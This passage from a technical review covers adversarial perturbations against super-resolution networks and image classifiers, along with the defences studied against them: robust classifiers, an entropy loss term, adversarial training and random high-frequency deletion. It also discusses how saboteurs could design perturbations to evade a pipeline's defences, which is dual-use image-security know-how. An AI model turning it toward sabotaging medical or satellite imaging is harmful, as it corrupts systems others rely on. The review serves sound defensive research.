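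Shrinking and enlarging made every perturbation more effective against the other classifier. With CAR ×2 and ε = 3, the fooling rate rose from 12.7% to 27.4%. Rajabi and colleagues conclude that super-resolution networks amplify the perturbation. Amplification alone should also have raised the rates on the L2 classifier, but three of those four rates fell and the fourth barely changed.

Shrinking and enlarging the image may have had two opposing effects. It spoils the perturbation's fit to the L2 classifier, which lowers the fooling rate, but it also removes real detail, so any disturbance is more likely to change the label. The other classifier would show mainly the second effect, since the perturbation was never fitted to it. A random-noise control would show how much of the rise comes from the loss of detail.

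The operator pays for robustness on every clean picture. An ordinary classifier labelled 76.13% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 57.90% for the L2 classifier and 47.91% for the other. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many pictures carry a perturbation. Take the best case for the operator, in which perturbations always fool the ordinary classifier and never the robust one. If a share s of the pictures is perturbed, the ordinary classifier labels 76.13% × (1 − s) of all pictures correctly. The L2 classifier does better only if

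s > 1 − 57.90/76.13 ≈ 24%

For the other robust classifier, the threshold is 37%. Since perturbations do sometimes fool robust classifiers, the real thresholds are higher. (This calculation ignores the errors that enlargement itself causes.)

An operator could limit the drawbacks of a robust classifier by sending it only the images that a detector flags as possibly perturbed. Several such detectors exist, but as Rajabi and colleagues point out, detecting a perturbation does not give the operator the correct label.

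Rajabi and colleagues did not test robust classifiers against the LR route or the universal face pattern, the perturbations that had worked best against ordinary classifiers. An owner taking the LR route would presumably need a small robust local model, which takes longer to train than an ordinary VGG-11 because every training step includes an attack.

### Retraining the super-resolution network

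In their 2020 study, Choi and colleagues tried to make the super-resolution network itself less sensitive. They add a second term to its training loss:

L = L_r + λ · L_e

L_r is the usual difference between the output and the HR original, and λ sets the weight of the new term, L_e. L_e measures how unpredictable the values are in the last layer before the super-resolution network enlarges the picture. A small auxiliary network estimates the probability p of the narrow interval around each value, and L_e is the average of −log₂ p. A value contributes 6 bits if the values spread evenly over 64 intervals (p = 1/64), but only 1 bit if half of them fall into its interval. The super-resolution network therefore learns to produce similar values for different pictures, and a small change to the LR image moves them less. Choi and colleagues also add random noise to these values during training.

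The main example uses the smaller version of EDSR and a four-level attack that disrupts a network's internal values instead of its output. The new term raised the PSNR between the clean and perturbed outputs from 31.65 dB to 41.03 dB, which reduces the typical error from 6.7 grey levels to 2.3. That attack was the weaker of the study's two main attacks. Against the stronger one, the iterated sign method, the new term still helped all six networks at budgets of one, two and four levels, except that CARN, already the most robust of the six in most tests, did not improve at four levels.

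The operator can adjust how much image quality is lost by changing λ. With λ at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, the PSNR between clean enlargements and the HR originals was 27.54, 27.53, 27.28 and 26.41 dB, respectively. The main tests used λ = 1 for this network, which lowered PSNR by about a quarter of a decibel. Even λ = 10 lowered it slightly less than random resizing did.

The random noise did not help by itself, because the network learned to produce larger internal values whose differences exceeded the noise. Applying the new term to the first layer was much less effective, perhaps because later layers amplified what remained of the perturbation. Combining the term with adversarial training worked best.

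All these attacks used gradients from the network under test. A network that responds weakly to small changes may also give an attacker poor gradients, which would make it look more robust than it is. Testing it with perturbations computed on another network would be a useful check, and an owner without access to the network under test would have to use such perturbations anyway.

Adversarial training works for super-resolution much as it does for classifiers, except that the correct answer is the high-resolution (HR) original instead of a label. *Generalized Real-World Super-Resolution through Adversarial Robustness* (Castillo, Escobar et al., 2021) starts with an ESRGAN network trained on clean images. Each training round uses a two-step search for a perturbation of at most 14 grey levels that makes the enlargement as bad as possible, measured by pixel differences and perceptual similarity.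 The network is then trained to produce the HR original from the perturbed image.

On two collections of artificially corrupted pictures, this halved the average LPIPS distance from the originals, from 0.60 to 0.30. (The text gives the improvement as 0.35, but the published scores differ by 0.30.) However, the aim was to handle camera noise and similar faults, and none of the reported tests used adversarial perturbations. The best settings for those faults may not suit security. Longer searches during training gave slightly worse results (an average distance of 0.32 for four to eight steps), but a network trained against a two-step attack may still be vulnerable to a longer one.

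Yue, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, remove part of the perturbation inside the network. They observed that attacks on super-resolution add mostly high frequencies. Their method uses the discrete cosine transform to convert the image, or the network's internal values, into frequencies. It keeps all the low frequencies, deletes some of the high ones at random and converts the result back. The boundary between low and high also varies at random, from 43% to 50% of the way from the lowest frequency to the highest.

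According to the paper's explanation, the method should delete higher frequencies more often. The published formula does the reverse, since it keeps a frequency at distance r with probability r. Anyone implementing the method should check which version the code uses.

Deleting high frequencies also blurs clean images, so a small detector first examines the image's frequencies and skips the deletion if the image seems clean. The next table shows what each part contributes. Its PSNR values compare the enlarged image with the true HR image, so even a perfect defence could hardly exceed the score for clean images.

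| Version of the network | Clean (dB) | 4 levels (dB) | 8 levels (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CDC) | 29.33 | 23.05 | 18.98 |
| Adversarial training only | 29.27 | 23.78 | 22.13 |
| Random deletion only | 28.56 | 25.81 | 23.97 |
| Both | 28.45 | 27.67 | 26.73 |
| Both, with the detector | 29.30 | 27.65 | 26.88 |

The full method recovers most of the lost quality and barely reduces the quality of clean pictures, because the detector recovers 0.85 dB on them. At eight levels, the method beat the best of four other defences, which included JPEG compression and random resizing, by 1.05 dB.

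An operator may not need a defence against small perturbations. CARN without one scored 28.72 dB at one level, above the full method's 28.61 dB, and was 0.2 dB behind at two levels. Its clean score was 28.94 dB, so choosing this small network lowers the clean score by about 0.4 dB.

The detector is the most obvious target for a perturber who knows the method. Yue and colleagues did not attack it during training. A perturbation with the frequency pattern of a clean image could make the network skip the deletion, leaving adversarial training as the only protection.

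Later work trains on more kinds of damage. Luo, Wu and Guo (2023), in *AND*, criticise the two previous methods for considering only adversarial noise. They place a second network in front of the super-resolution network, which at first only shrinks the picture. They then search for the small changes to its weights that do the most harm, which can produce blur, colour shifts and compression-like faults as well as noise. Goswami and Rajagopalan (2022), in *Robust Unpaired Single Image Super-Resolution of Faces*, do something similar for faces, with faults learned from real low-quality pictures. They sample the loss at several points, fit a curved surface to the samples and calculate where it peaks, rather than climbing the gradient step by step. Both methods are mainly meant for poor cameras and poor conditions.

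An operator who downloads a ready-made robust network also risks getting one whose weights someone has altered. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* addresses this danger.

### Robust super-resolution with a classifier behind it

None of these studies of robust super-resolution measured whether a classifier labels the output correctly. Rajabi and colleagues identified this as an open question in 2022, and no published test seems to have answered it. The closest evidence comes from a related task, combining an infrared image with an ordinary photograph of the same scene. In *A²RNet*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a network for that task on perturbed inputs and report that later tasks using the combined image also held up well under attack.

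Robust super-resolution may be less effective against an owner's perturbation than against the attacks used in training, because those attacks are designed to damage the picture, whereas the owner's perturbation is designed to change the label. Patterns computed on classifiers are also coarser, so deleting high frequencies might remove less of the owner's perturbation, and the detector might miss it.

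A robust network may also stop amplifying a perturbation without removing it. In the LR route, the perturbation of 2.6 grey levels that fooled ResNet101 on 88.8% of pictures had grown about threefold in CAR's output. A network that copied it into the enlargement without amplifying it would still pass 2.6 levels to the classifier. That might be enough to fool the classifier on pictures that were already close to a wrong label. To do better, the network would have to separate the perturbation from the picture and subtract it. Adversarial training rewards this, but only for the kinds of perturbation it includes.

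An operator could counter these perturbations by training the super-resolution network with the classifier attached. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues trained a super-resolution network to cause classification errors by combining a classification loss with an image-quality loss. An operator could combine the same losses to train a network to prevent errors, using perturbed low-resolution images as input and correct labels as the target. The resulting network would be suited to one classifier, and the operator would need to check its accuracy on clean images as carefully as its robustness.

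### Who moves last

An owner cannot change the perturbation in copies of a published picture that others have saved, but the operator can respond at any time by adding a filter, changing the classifier or trying a new super-resolution network. It therefore matters little to this operator that nobody has tested one-pixel resizing against a perturber who expects it.

A saboteur often acts after the operator has chosen its defences. A hospital or satellite agency uses the same pipeline on new images for years, so a saboteur who learns how it works can design perturbations to evade its defences. Such an operator should rely only on defences that have withstood attacks by people who knew how they worked.

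The operator may be able to add a countermeasure without training a new model. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) uses existing super-resolution networks to remove protective perturbations from portraits. The networks that restored pictures best on standard tests were not necessarily the best at removing perturbations, so an operator has reason to try several.

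Trying several different pipelines can help the operator even when the fooling rate is high. Suppose each pipeline fails on a given picture with probability 95.8%, the rate Rajabi and colleagues quote in their abstract, and the failures are independent. The chance that ten different pipelines all fail is 0.958¹⁰, or about 65%, so at least one gives the right answer about a third of the time. Real pipelines share weaknesses, so extra attempts help less than this. The operator must also work out which answer is right, for example by comparing the picture with other photographs of each candidate.

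Rajabi and colleagues accept that perturbations, unlike cryptography, offer no guarantee against future methods. They conclude that perturbations may be better suited to making unauthorised recognition less effective across a population than to protecting individuals. At a fooling rate of 95.8%, an operator would still recognise about 42 people in every 1,000, and none of them could know in advance that the perturbation would fail on their picture.

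The computing time that countermeasures need supports the same conclusion. TVT, a recent network in the portrait study, took more than 27 seconds per picture. Rajabi and colleagues put the database of the face-search company Clearview AI at three billion photographs. At TVT's speed, one machine would need more than 2,500 years to process them all. An operator looking for one particular person can easily spend 27 seconds on a picture, and can try several other networks as well.
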